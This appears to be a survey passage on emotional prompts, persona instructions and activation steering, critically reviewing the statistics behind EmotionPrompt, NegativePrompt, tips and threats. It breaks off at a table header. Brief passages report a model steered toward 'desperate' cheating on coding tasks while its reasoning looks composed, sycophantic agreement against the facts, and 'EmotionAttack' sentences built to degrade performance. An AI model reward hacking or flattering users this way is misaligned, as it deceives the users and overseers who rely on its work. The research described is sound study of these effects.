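# Emotional Prompts and Persona Instructions as Ways to Control Language Models

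## What emotional prompts, persona instructions and steering are

Emotional prompts and persona instructions are two ways of changing what a large language model writes by changing the text it receives. An emotional prompt is an ordinary request with an emotional sentence added, for example "This is very important to my career". A persona instruction tells the model who it is ("You are a physicist") or what character it has. Steering is a third method, which changes some of the numbers the model computes while it runs and leaves the text alone.

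Suppose a shop uses a language model to draft replies to complaints. A customer writes, mostly in capitals, that a kettle came two weeks late and cracked, and demands a refund. The drafts sound flustered, and the shop wants calmer ones. Emotional prompts, persona instructions and steering could all plausibly help, but they act at different places, and understanding where requires some knowledge of how the model works.

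### How a model turns text into more text

A language model works on tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A letter to a customer takes a few hundred repetitions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The calculation uses only the tokens so far and the weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Editing a prompt changes the tokens to the right of the bar.

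The standard design for such models, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, is the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Researchers call all the numbers computed along the way activations. The vector that runs through the whole stack at each token position has its own name, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

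h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, which is how a sentence at the top of a prompt can affect a word the model produces much later. The feed-forward term uses only the current position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a channel that all the components share. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a steering vector added from outside the model enters in the same way.

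After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. If the logit of "sorry" rises by 1 while the others stay the same, the odds of "sorry" against any other token grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the model picks "sorry", it writes the rest of the letter with that word in its context, so a small internal change can lead to a rather different letter.

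### The assistant character and the system prompt

A language model is first pretrained to predict how documents continue, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers then get it to respond as an assistant. They format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's part. In post-training, they adjust the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate, and less harmful. On this account, the model learns from human text to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. The three researchers are unsure how complete the account is.

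A chat model without a persona instruction already has a persona, the default Assistant, so tests of a persona instruction measure gains or losses relative to that default. The default is fairly easy to shift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and concluded that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely.

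The system prompt is the text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Its name varies. For example, OpenAI (2024) renamed its "system" messages "developer" messages. A system prompt can be a single sentence, like the example in Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting best practices* that makes the model a coding assistant specializing in Python. It can also be longer, like the example in Anthropic's *keep claude in character* that gives a company chatbot a name, a list of duties and a professional, concise tone. The network processes either one as additional tokens at the start of the sequence.

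### Three ways to ask for a calmer reply

The shop's starting point is a bare request: "Draft a reply to this customer."

To make it an emotional prompt, the shop adds a sentence at the end. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, wrote eleven such sentences, and the best known is about the user's career. The shop would add it in the hope that high stakes bring out more careful work, even though the sentence isn't about calm or customers. The shop could also pick a more soothing sentence, such as "Take your time, you are good at this."

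Researchers use the term "emotion prompting" loosely. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompts such as "You are happy today", although such a sentence describes the model itself and so is close to a persona instruction. Two studies of "emotion prompting" may therefore have tested quite different sentences, which is worth checking before comparing them.

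A persona instruction in the shop's system prompt might read: "You are a customer-service agent with twenty years of experience. You stay calm when people shout." The first sentence gives an occupation and the second a trait. People usually include an occupation to get knowledge and a trait to get a particular manner.

A plain instruction such as "Reply calmly" is neither an emotional prompt nor a persona instruction, and it is the obvious baseline for judging both. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) recommends something similar, on the grounds that stating the desired perspective often works better than assigning a role.

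With steering, the request stays exactly as it was. While the model runs, a program makes this change:

h ← h + αv

- h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position.
- The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". Every later layer then works from the new value.
- v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h. The shop would use an emotion vector for "calm", which researchers obtain by comparing activations on texts that express calm with activations on other texts. If v corresponds to a character trait, it is a persona vector, and the arithmetic is the same.
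- α is the steering strength. At zero nothing changes, and larger values push further along v. A negative α pushes the other way, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, suppresses the trait.

For example, if h had two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, −0.8) and α = 0.5, the new h would be (2.3, 0.6). If this happens after the last layer, and we ignore the rescaling step, the logit of a token whose row in the output matrix is u changes by α(u · v), so tokens whose rows point the same way as v become more likely. This simple rule doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the remaining layers transform the new h. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the same vector can have different effects depending on the state it is added to.

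To apply the formula, the experimenter chooses a direction, strength, layer and token position (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*). These choices vary considerably between studies. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Lu and colleagues add theirs at every token position in a middle layer.

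α also has no common unit. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, state strengths relative to the average length of the residual-stream vector at the relevant layer. *Steering Awareness* leaves v at whatever length the extraction produced, so a strength of 0.5 in one paper is not equivalent to 0.5 in the other.

Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which an ordinary chat window does not give.

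### Correct answers, tone and conduct

If one of these methods makes the drafts calmer, the shop still has to check whether they state the refund policy correctly and treat the customer honestly. People who try to control a model usually want to improve its tone, its accuracy or its honesty, and they do not always say which.

Correctness is easiest to score, because the tester can compare the output with a key. For example, the tester can check whether the letter gives the right number of days for returns.

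Tone is how the text reads. Psychologists often describe it with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these two axes in 1980. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same axes to language models, with each scale running from −1 to +1. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, and relief is pleasant and low in arousal. A shop that asks only for a more positive tone could get a gushing reply ("We're SO excited to make this right!"), which is positive in valence but also high in arousal. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for the sense of being in control.

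Conduct is what the model does during the task. One example is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In the shop's case, if the customer insists that the courier dropped the kettle, the model might agree in its draft even though the delivery record shows otherwise. Another example is cheating, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem they were meant to check, which programmers call a reward hack.

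Success with one of these targets is poor evidence of success with the others. A calm letter can still be wrong or dishonest. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that steering a model toward "desperate" made it cheat more on coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning still read as composed. A change aimed at one target can also affect another. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered models toward lower arousal, which is roughly what the shop wants, sycophancy fell but refusals rose, and a refusal would do little to help a customer with a broken kettle.

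Advocates of the two prompting methods have also claimed different benefits. Li and colleagues scored their emotional sentences largely on benchmark tasks with right answers. Anthropic's guide recommends giving Claude a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". That reason doesn't concern accuracy, so neither claim supports the other.

### What "surface-level" means

Critics sometimes call emotional prompts surface-level, a term Sun, Li and colleagues use for studies that treat emotion as a matter of style. They add that prompts give imprecise control because the model has to infer the kind and intensity of an emotion from words. The second complaint seems fair, since nobody can write a sentence that is 30 percent calmer than another and be confident that the model will interpret it that way.

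A prompt changes a model's internal activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images under different instructions and compared the activations. On their measure, the difference grew with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. The pattern held across three language models and three models that also take images.

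In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) express a prompt's effect as steering. They take a reply that a model wrote under an instruction and run it through the model twice, with and without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the change the instruction made at each token. That change is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas the usual steering formula adds the same αv at every token. Zhu and Zhu prove a related result for a single attention head with the rest of the context held fixed. Under a fairly weak condition, adding the right vector to an existing token gives exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. They do not claim this for a whole model.

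Prompting and steering both work through the model's activations, but they differ in what a person chooses and sees. Someone who writes a prompt chooses the words and sees the answer. They don't choose the resulting change in activations, and in normal use nobody looks at it. Someone who steers chooses the direction and size of that change, though not its later effects. Prompting is best called "surface-level" only in the sense that the person chooses and sees only text.

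The way someone changes a model's behavior also doesn't determine how they measure the effect. A researcher can write an ordinary emotional prompt and then measure how it changed the activations, and an engineer can steer a model and judge the result only by reading the letter it wrote, as a prompt writer would.

### Why anyone expected wording and roles to matter

Li and colleagues reasoned that because encouragement, confidence and the opinions of others affect how well people perform, sentences that express them might affect a model too. This argument is weak on its own, since a model has no job or teacher's approval at stake.

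A better explanation starts from the training text. Anthropic points out that angry and satisfied customers write different messages, so a system that predicts human writing does better if it represents the difference. The shop's model learned from a great many complaints and the answers to them. Shanahan and colleagues reason similarly about roles, arguing that after a description of a character, the most likely continuation is what someone fitting that description would write, and the training data contains a huge number of characters from novels, screenplays and interviews.

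This argument gives good reason to expect a change in tone, because mood and role plainly shape how people write. It gives some reason to expect a change in conduct, since people under pressure sometimes cut corners. It gives much less reason to expect more accurate answers. A person whose career depends on a reply may write a longer or more anxious one without getting more of it right. A role also cannot supply missing facts. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Playing a knowledgeable assistant, it would still name France as the champions, and telling it that it is a football historian would not help.

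## Writing an emotional prompt, and what the first experiments found

The first large test of emotional prompts, by Li and colleagues, mostly measured accuracy, where there was the least reason to expect a gain. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative improvements of 8.00% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. Both figures come from picking the best of eleven emotional sentences after seeing the scores, and a typical sentence improved performance far less.

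### Eleven sentences and three theories

They put the emotional sentence right after the task statement and before any worked examples. The model and the task's wording stay the same, so any difference in score should come from the new sentence or from chance.

Li and colleagues drew on three psychological theories to write the sentences. Self-monitoring is the habit of adjusting one's behavior to how other people will react, and it inspired "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure." Social cognitive theory holds, among other things, that people who believe in their own abilities try harder and persist longer. It inspired encouragement such as "Take pride in your work and give it your best." Cognitive emotion regulation theory describes how people manage their feelings, for instance by seeing a difficulty in a new light. It inspired the sentences that ask whether the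 model is sure, which Li and colleagues also list under self-monitoring.

The experiments don't really test these theories. A higher score after a pep talk isn't evidence that the model had low self-confidence. Li and colleagues also concede in their conclusion that, according to psychologists, emotional stimuli don't simply improve people's reasoning, so the theories gave little reason to expect better answers even from humans.

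Two of the eleven sentences contain ordinary instructions. The first asks only for a confidence score between 0 and 1 and has no obvious emotional content. The sixth mentions the user's career but also asks for a confidence score and a short explanation of the answer. The sixth performed best of the eleven on the harder set of tasks, but nobody can tell from the result whether mentioning the career or asking for an explanation was responsible.

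The same problem affects a test of combinations, in which Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT two or three of the sentences at once. They concluded that more emotional stimuli generally work better. But their main evidence comes from comparing pairs of sentences with the same pairs plus a third, which is always the plain request for a confidence score.

### What the scores were

Li and colleagues tested six models, all now several generations old: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used 45 tasks from two collections. The 24 tasks from Instruction Induction were fairly easy, such as adding two numbers or giving the opposite of a word, and were scored by percent accuracy. The 21 from BIG-Bench were harder and were scored on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert. A model that does worse than guessing can score below 0.

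For each task they had one prompt written by people and one written by Automatic Prompt Engineer, a program that uses a language model to write instructions. They ran every prompt without worked examples ("zero-shot") and also ran the Instruction Induction prompts with five ("few-shot"), which makes six comparisons. The scores below are averages over all six models, and the two gain columns are calculated by dividing those scores.

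| Tasks and prompt | No added sentence | Average of eleven | Best of eleven | Gain, average | Gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human prompt, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 6.95% |
| Instruction Induction, machine prompt, no examples | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.38% |
| Instruction Induction, human prompt, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.23% |
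| Instruction Induction, machine prompt, five examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| BIG-Bench, human prompt | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, machine prompt | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 117.6% | 212.6% |

The "best of eleven" column uses the highest-scoring sentence for each task. Its four gains on Instruction Induction average 8.00%, and its two gains on BIG-Bench average 115%, which match the headline figures. The same calculation with the average sentence gives about 2.2% and 61%.

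Even the 61% comes mostly from dividing by a very small number. On BIG-Bench, ChatGPT scored 5.12 with the machine-written prompts, which were poor, and 20.10 with the human-written ones. An added sentence raised the 5.12 to 9.92 on average, which is a real improvement but still only about half the score of the human-written prompts with nothing added.

With a human-written prompt and no examples, which is how most people use a chatbot, the average emotional sentence added a third of a point on Instruction Induction. It helped three models and hurt the other three, and GPT-4 fell from 80.75 to 78.96. The best evidence for the method is in the third row, where the prompt included five worked examples and the average emotional sentence helped all six models, by about two points overall. This doesn't show that the emotion was responsible, because the comparison didn't include a neutral added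 sentence.

Li and colleagues also point out that EmotionPrompt mostly beat "Let's think step by step", a well-known addition that asks a model to reason before it answers. That addition was a weak baseline here, since it cut GPT-4's zero-shot score from 80.75 to 59.72, probably because these tasks call for a short, exact answer and the scoring penalized anything longer.

### Why the best of eleven looks good even if nothing works

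Suppose the shop from the previous section has 100 old complaints for which it knows the right decision. Its model gets 50% right in the long run, and no added sentence changes that. In any single run the score will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

So one useless sentence might score 47 and another 54. The shop tries eleven of them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The largest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 8 points (1.59 × 5). The shop should therefore expect its best sentence to score about 58, and could report a relative improvement of 16% even though the sentence has no effect.

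Most tasks in the study had 100 questions, but a few from Instruction Induction had 15 to 25. With 16 questions, the standard deviation is 12.5 points and the expected surplus grows to about 20 points.

These figures assume that the eleven scores are independent. They are actually correlated, because every emotional sentence is tested on the same questions, and a question that is easy without the sentence is still easy with it. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the surplus shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value under independence.

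How far it shrinks in practice depends on how many answers change when the prompt is altered in a meaningless way. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, added a single space to the end of ChatGPT's prompts. More than 500 of 11,000 answers changed, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. At a similar rate, if any two of the eleven useless sentences differed on about 5 answers in 100, and luck decided which sentence got each of them right, the correlation would be 0.9 and the winner would still look about 2.5 points too good.

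In the first row of the table, the best of the eleven scores is 3.3 points above their average. The comparison is loose, since tasks differ in difficulty and adding a whole sentence probably changes more answers than adding a space. Li and colleagues also ran three of the models at a temperature of 0.7, where the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. But luck could plausibly account for most of the 3.3-point gap.

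It may not account for all of it, since a particular sentence might really suit a particular task. Testing this requires choosing the sentence on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, the held-out data. The "best" column uses the same questions for choosing and scoring.

The paper's claim that larger models may benefit more also rests on best-of-eleven gains, so it has the same weakness. It doesn't fit those gains very well either. Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), gained the most, at 9.58 points, while BLOOM, with 176 billion, gained 0.51.

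### Truthfulness scores and human raters

Li and colleagues also ran three of the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. They used two other models, trained for the purpose, to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The reported improvements are 19 percentage points for truthfulness and 12 for informativeness. Each figure is again for the best of the eleven sentences, which may differ between the two measures.

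For ChatGPT, the request for a confidence score raised informativeness from 0.53 to 0.94 but lowered truthfulness from 0.75 to 0.61. With one of the sentences, Vicuna scored a perfect 1.00 for truthfulness but 0.00 for informativeness, which a model can do by never giving a definite answer. On average over the eleven sentences, ChatGPT improved on both measures, to 0.80 for truthfulness and 0.68 for informativeness. Vicuna's average informativeness fell from 0.32 to 0.05, and Flan-T5-Large became no more truthful and slightly less informative.

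GPT-4 answered 30 open-ended questions twice, once with an emotional prompt and once without. Then 106 participants, 95 of them students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The answers to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average. With so many raters, the study gives a good idea of what people thought of these particular answers. It is weaker evidence about emotional prompts in general, because GPT-4 wrote only one pair of answers per question, and a second pair might have been rated differently.

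Some of the printed examples also suggest that the raters were rewarding other things. The "emotional" answer to the question of whether AIDS patients are unworthy of sympathy opens with a confidence score of 1 and then lists five numbered reasons. The sixth text, which asks for reasons, seems to have prompted this format, and under the rating scale, answers with illustrative examples earned top marks for performance. Another answer, on whether Western culture is individualistic and Chinese culture family-oriented, describes Western culture twice in nearly the same words and, at least as printed, never discusses Chinese culture. Li and colleagues cite it as a more responsible depiction of both cultures.

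They report two questions on which the emotional prompt did worse. On one, GPT-4 wrote "completely" and "will not" where the plain prompt had produced "generally", and they suspect that sentences about high stakes push the model toward more definite language. Such a change in manner is easier to believe than a gain in accuracy. More definite language could also cause problems for a shop whose refund policy has exceptions.

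### The explanation from attention

To explain why EmotionPrompt works, Li and colleagues looked at which words in the prompt mattered most to the output. They used Flan-T5-Large, the smallest of their models, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each word they computed a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. They took the size of the gradient as the word's importance and averaged it over the test items.

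The researchers found that several of the emotional sentences made the words of the original instruction more important, and that positive words such as "confidence" and "success" contributed a lot themselves. On four of the eight tasks, positive words made up more than half of the total contribution. The researchers concluded that emotional sentences enrich the model's representation of the task.

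This is decent evidence that the model's output depends on the added words, but it doesn't show that the dependence is useful, because a word that pushes the model toward the wrong answer can have just as large a gradient. Flan-T5-Large is also an awkward choice for an analysis meant to explain an improvement, because its average zero-shot score on Instruction Induction fell from 25.25 to 22.93 when Li and colleagues added the emotional sentences. Later work on emotion vectors found that such sentences do shift a model's activations, but a shift in activations doesn't by itself mean better answers.

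### Insults seem to work too

If encouraging sentences improve a model's performance because they are encouraging, discouraging ones should worsen it. *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried ten discouraging or gloomy sentences, including "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" In three of the ten, the user complains of jealousy, regret or boredom. Cheng Li and Jindong Wang, listed first and second on the EmotionPrompt paper, also worked on this one, which used the same 45 tasks.

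Wang and colleagues again drew on three theories. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to resolve the conflict. Social comparison theory is about how people judge themselves against others, and stress and coping theory is about how they deal with pressure. In each case, Wang and colleagues hoped that the discomfort would improve the model's performance.

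They report improvements of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. These figures too can be reproduced exactly from the results for the best sentence, this time the best of ten. When added to a human-written prompt without examples, the average discouraging sentence lowered the Instruction Induction score from 56.08 to 54.37 and raised the BIG-Bench score slightly, from 14.31 to 14.96. With five worked examples, it helped all five models and raised the score from 59.47 to 64.15.

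So praise and insults had similar effects. Both gave little or no benefit when the prompt had no examples, and a few points when it did. The simplest guess is that the emotion isn't causing the gain. Perhaps any extra sentence between the instruction and the examples would help, for instance by separating the two more clearly. A neutral sentence in the same place, say about the weather, would have been an easy check, but the main results table of *NegativePrompt* doesn't include one either.

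Wang and colleagues also repeated the attention analysis with the same model on the same film-review task, and this time the words that stood out were "never", "challenging", "regret" and "boredom". The method highlighted positive words in one paper and negative words in the other, so it may simply be picking out prominent words near the end of a prompt.

Wang and colleagues compare their percentages with those for EmotionPrompt and conclude that negative sentences work better on Instruction Induction and positive ones on BIG-Bench. The two sets of experiments are too different to support this conclusion. With five examples and no emotional sentence, Llama 2 scores 5.08 on Instruction Induction in the first paper and 59.39 in the second. Vicuna's baseline for truthfulness is 0.77 in one and 0.39 in the other. Different model versions, prompt formats or scoring could each explain these gaps,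 which are far larger than the effect of any emotional sentence.

### Sentences meant to do harm

*The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a broader follow-up by the EmotionPrompt team, extended the list to 21 helpful sentences and added "EmotionAttack", a set of sentences and pictures meant to make models perform worse. Some attacks are bad news, such as "Your friend Bob is dead", and others are emotional scenes, such as "A baby is crying sadly".

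The helpful sentences did better here than in the first paper. Across Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the average sentence raised the zero-shot score on Instruction Induction from 62.8% to 65.4% and the BIG-Bench score from 12.28 to 14.50, and every model improved in every setting. These are the group's best published average results, and they deserve some weight. But GPT-4 gained 1.6 points without examples, after losing 1.8 in the same setting in the first paper. The list of sentences had changed, but an effect that switches sign between two papers from the same group isn't reliable. The table of results again has no row for neutral sentences.

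The attacks lowered scores, sometimes drastically. GPT-4 added two numbers without error under the plain prompt but got only 16% right under attack. It could surely still add, so it probably replied to the emotional news instead, or gave the sum along with condolences in a form the scoring didn't accept.

The helpful sentences also came after the task, while the attacks came before it, so it is hard to conclude that good feelings help and bad feelings hurt. In the appendix, pleasant texts lowered scores too. On six tasks with ChatGPT, the text about a crying baby lowered the average score from 0.54 to 0.35, but "A child is laughing joyfully" lowered it to 0.40, and a text about a contentedly purring cat lowered it to 0.41. Three longer texts about blissful experiences, such as a surprise invitation to a dream vacation, lowered it to between 0.34 and 0.43.

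The results with pictures support the same conclusion. On Instruction Induction, a picture expressing happiness reduced the accuracy of LLaVa, a model that takes images, from 0.71 to 0.48, and so did pictures expressing surprise, disgust, sadness, anger and fear. Two other image models also each had the same score for all six emotions. Irrelevant material seems to distract these models, and the emotion it expresses makes little difference.

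Li and colleagues prefer to explain the effect by analogy with the brain. They averaged Llama 2's internal vectors for the helpful sentences and decoded the average back into text, which gave nonsense strings, one of which began "llamadoagneVer". Adding such strings to prompts raised scores for GPT-4 as well as Llama 2. They call this the model's "dopamine", after the chemical the brain releases in response to rewards, and infer that models have a "reward area".

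Li and colleagues, though, define the reward area as the region that contains all the prompts that improve performance. Any prompt that helps is in the reward area by definition, so the idea doesn't explain why the prompt helps. And if gibberish can raise scores, encouragement as a human would understand it isn't necessary. Li and colleagues do present the analogy as only one possible explanation, and they state that the models do not have emotions themselves.

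### Tips and threats

While these papers were testing career worries and insults, a cruder version of the idea spread online. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, it began when the programmer Theia Vogel wrote a humorous post about ChatGPT asking for a tip for checking code, and another user wondered whether a tip would actually improve its work. To test this, Vogel added one of three endings to a request for code: a refusal to tip, an offer of $20 for a perfect solution, or an offer of $200. Vogel ran each version five times.

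Vogel posted the results on December 1, 2023, and Search Engine Journal reported the figures. Compared with the plain request, answers were 2% shorter when Vogel ruled out a tip, 6% longer when the offer was $20 and 11% longer when it was $200. Vogel measured only length and ran each version only five times. Windows Central nevertheless claimed greater accuracy too in its headline, *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*. A customer waiting for news of a kettle would probably prefer a short answer, so a longer answer may be better or may just be longer.

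The trick entered the research literature the same month, when *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) included it in a list of 26 rules for writing prompts. Rule 6 is to offer a tip for a better solution, and rule 10 is to include the phrase "You will be penalized". Other rules recommend giving the model a role and, for those who want concise answers, leaving out "please" and "thank you". The paper reports average improvements of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy for GPT-4. Those averages cover the whole list, which also contains sensible rules like giving examples and breaking up complex tasks, so they are weak evidence about tips or penalties in particular. The paper's opening example combines a tip with a request for simple language, and that request could easily explain the better answer.

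Salinas and Morstatter cite Vogel's post as the inspiration for an early test. On 11 classification tasks, ChatGPT got 78.6% right with the plain prompt, 78.0% when told it would not get a tip, and between 78.1% and 78.3% when offered tips from $1 to $1,000. Researchers later ran larger controlled tests of tips and threats on later models.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave threats their most prominent endorsement on stage in Miami on May 20, 2025. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, an interviewer mentions getting "sassy" with Google's Gemini model, and Brin replies that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", even with physical violence. His example was a threat to kidnap the model, which the press picked up, as in Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*. Brin said that people in AI don't talk about this much because it makes them feel weird. He gave no figures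 and didn't say on which tasks the models did better.

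## Whether emotional wording works on later models

In tests on newer models and in tests with more questions, adding an emotional sentence usually changes accuracy by at most one or two percentage points, and it lowers accuracy about as often as it raises it. Emotional text has clearer effects on how a model writes and what it will go along with.

### Tips, threats and a shutdown email

Ten weeks after Brin's remark in Miami, a group at the Wharton School published a test of it. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared plain questions with questions that had one of eight additions. Some additions offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR. The rest were the career sentence from EmotionPrompt and two longer texts, an email about shutting the model down and a story about a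 mother with cancer.

The test used 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Only o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before it answers. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, so it gave 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

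Neither tips nor threats reliably helped. Testing eight prompt additions on five models and two sets of questions gave 80 comparisons with the baseline, of which 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold, so the additions probably had some effect. But 14 of the 15 involved the two Gemini models, some were drops in performance, and most of the effects were small. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference on either set.

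The shutdown email hurt performance the most. In the email, "Dan" asks "Ethan" to give the model a question and says the model will be shut down and replaced unless it is right in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models did much worse on MMLU-Pro with this email because they often responded to it instead of answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same on GPQA.

The largest gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points. None of the other models improved by a similar amount. Besides appealing to sympathy, the story describes the model as an expert, includes a request to complete the task fully and mentions a predecessor who was killed for not checking their own work. A hint to check one's work could help without any emotional wording.

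Meincke and colleagues also found large swings in accuracy on single questions, up to 36 percentage points better or 35 worse, and no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. These swings are weaker evidence than they look because luck alone could produce them. If a model gets a question right half of the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among 198 such questions, the largest difference would be around 39 points even if the wording had no effect.

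*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), an earlier report from the same Wharton group, gives better evidence that wording affects performance on individual questions. The group asked GPT-4o each GPQA question 100 times, starting with either "Please" or "I order you". Accuracy on some questions differed by as much as 60 points between the two wordings, far too much to be chance, but the gains and losses balanced out over the whole set. Politeness may not have caused the differences, since Salinas and Morstatter changed hundreds of answers by adding a space. Either way, a shop can't benefit from this effect unless it knows in advance which complaints the model will handle better with "Please".

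### Praise and threats on 2026 models

The Wharton models are old, and current ones may respond differently. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026, using four reasoning benchmarks. They asked the same questions with positive sentences, negative sentences and neutral wording, at three levels of intensity, and wrote down their main hypotheses beforehand.

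Positive and negative sentences led to almost identical accuracy, with a difference of 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). Any advantage of praise over threats on these tasks is therefore probably below half a point. Neutral wording scored 88.9%, and both kinds of emotional wording scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower, or roughly one more wrong answer in every 75 questions. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing several hypotheses (p ≈ 0.06).

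Joshi and colleagues then added a distracting text with no emotional content, and take the result as further evidence that emotional sentences merely distract. They decided on this check after seeing the main results, so it is less convincing than the rest, but the early papers needed this kind of control. Their criticism of EmotionPrompt is a little unfair in saying that its gains came from 13 to 20 items, since most of its tasks had 100 questions.

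Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, reach a similar conclusion after testing sentences about the user's own feelings, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They tried six emotions on six benchmarks, mostly with three open models: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, adding an emotional sentence before the question changed each of these models' scores by less than half a point. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, lost 1.8 points when the sentence was angry.

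They also checked whether weaknesses in the test could have hidden a real effect. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the math problem made little difference. On medical questions, it also made little difference to strengthen "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", or to replace sentences written by GPT-4o with ones written by graduate students. Paraphrasing the math problem itself lowered scores by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. Rewriting a request to sound more emotional could therefore do more harm than adding an emotional sentence and leaving the request alone.

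### Rude and polite questions

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite questions to 84.8% for very rude ones.

A difference of four percentage points on 50 questions amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and tested whether average scores differed between tones, which they did for most pairs. Such a test can show that GPT-4o consistently did better on these 50 questions when the wording was rude, but not that it would do better on another 50, because every run used the same questions.

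The pattern did not hold when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% on very polite questions, 80.4% on neutral ones and 82.6% on very rude ones. The paper also tested three other models and a larger set of 570 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and added extravagant flattery and death threats to the tones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reports a third experiment, which told the same models to reason step by step and made all the added texts about equally long. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy across tones.

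| Model | 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions | 570 questions, step by step |
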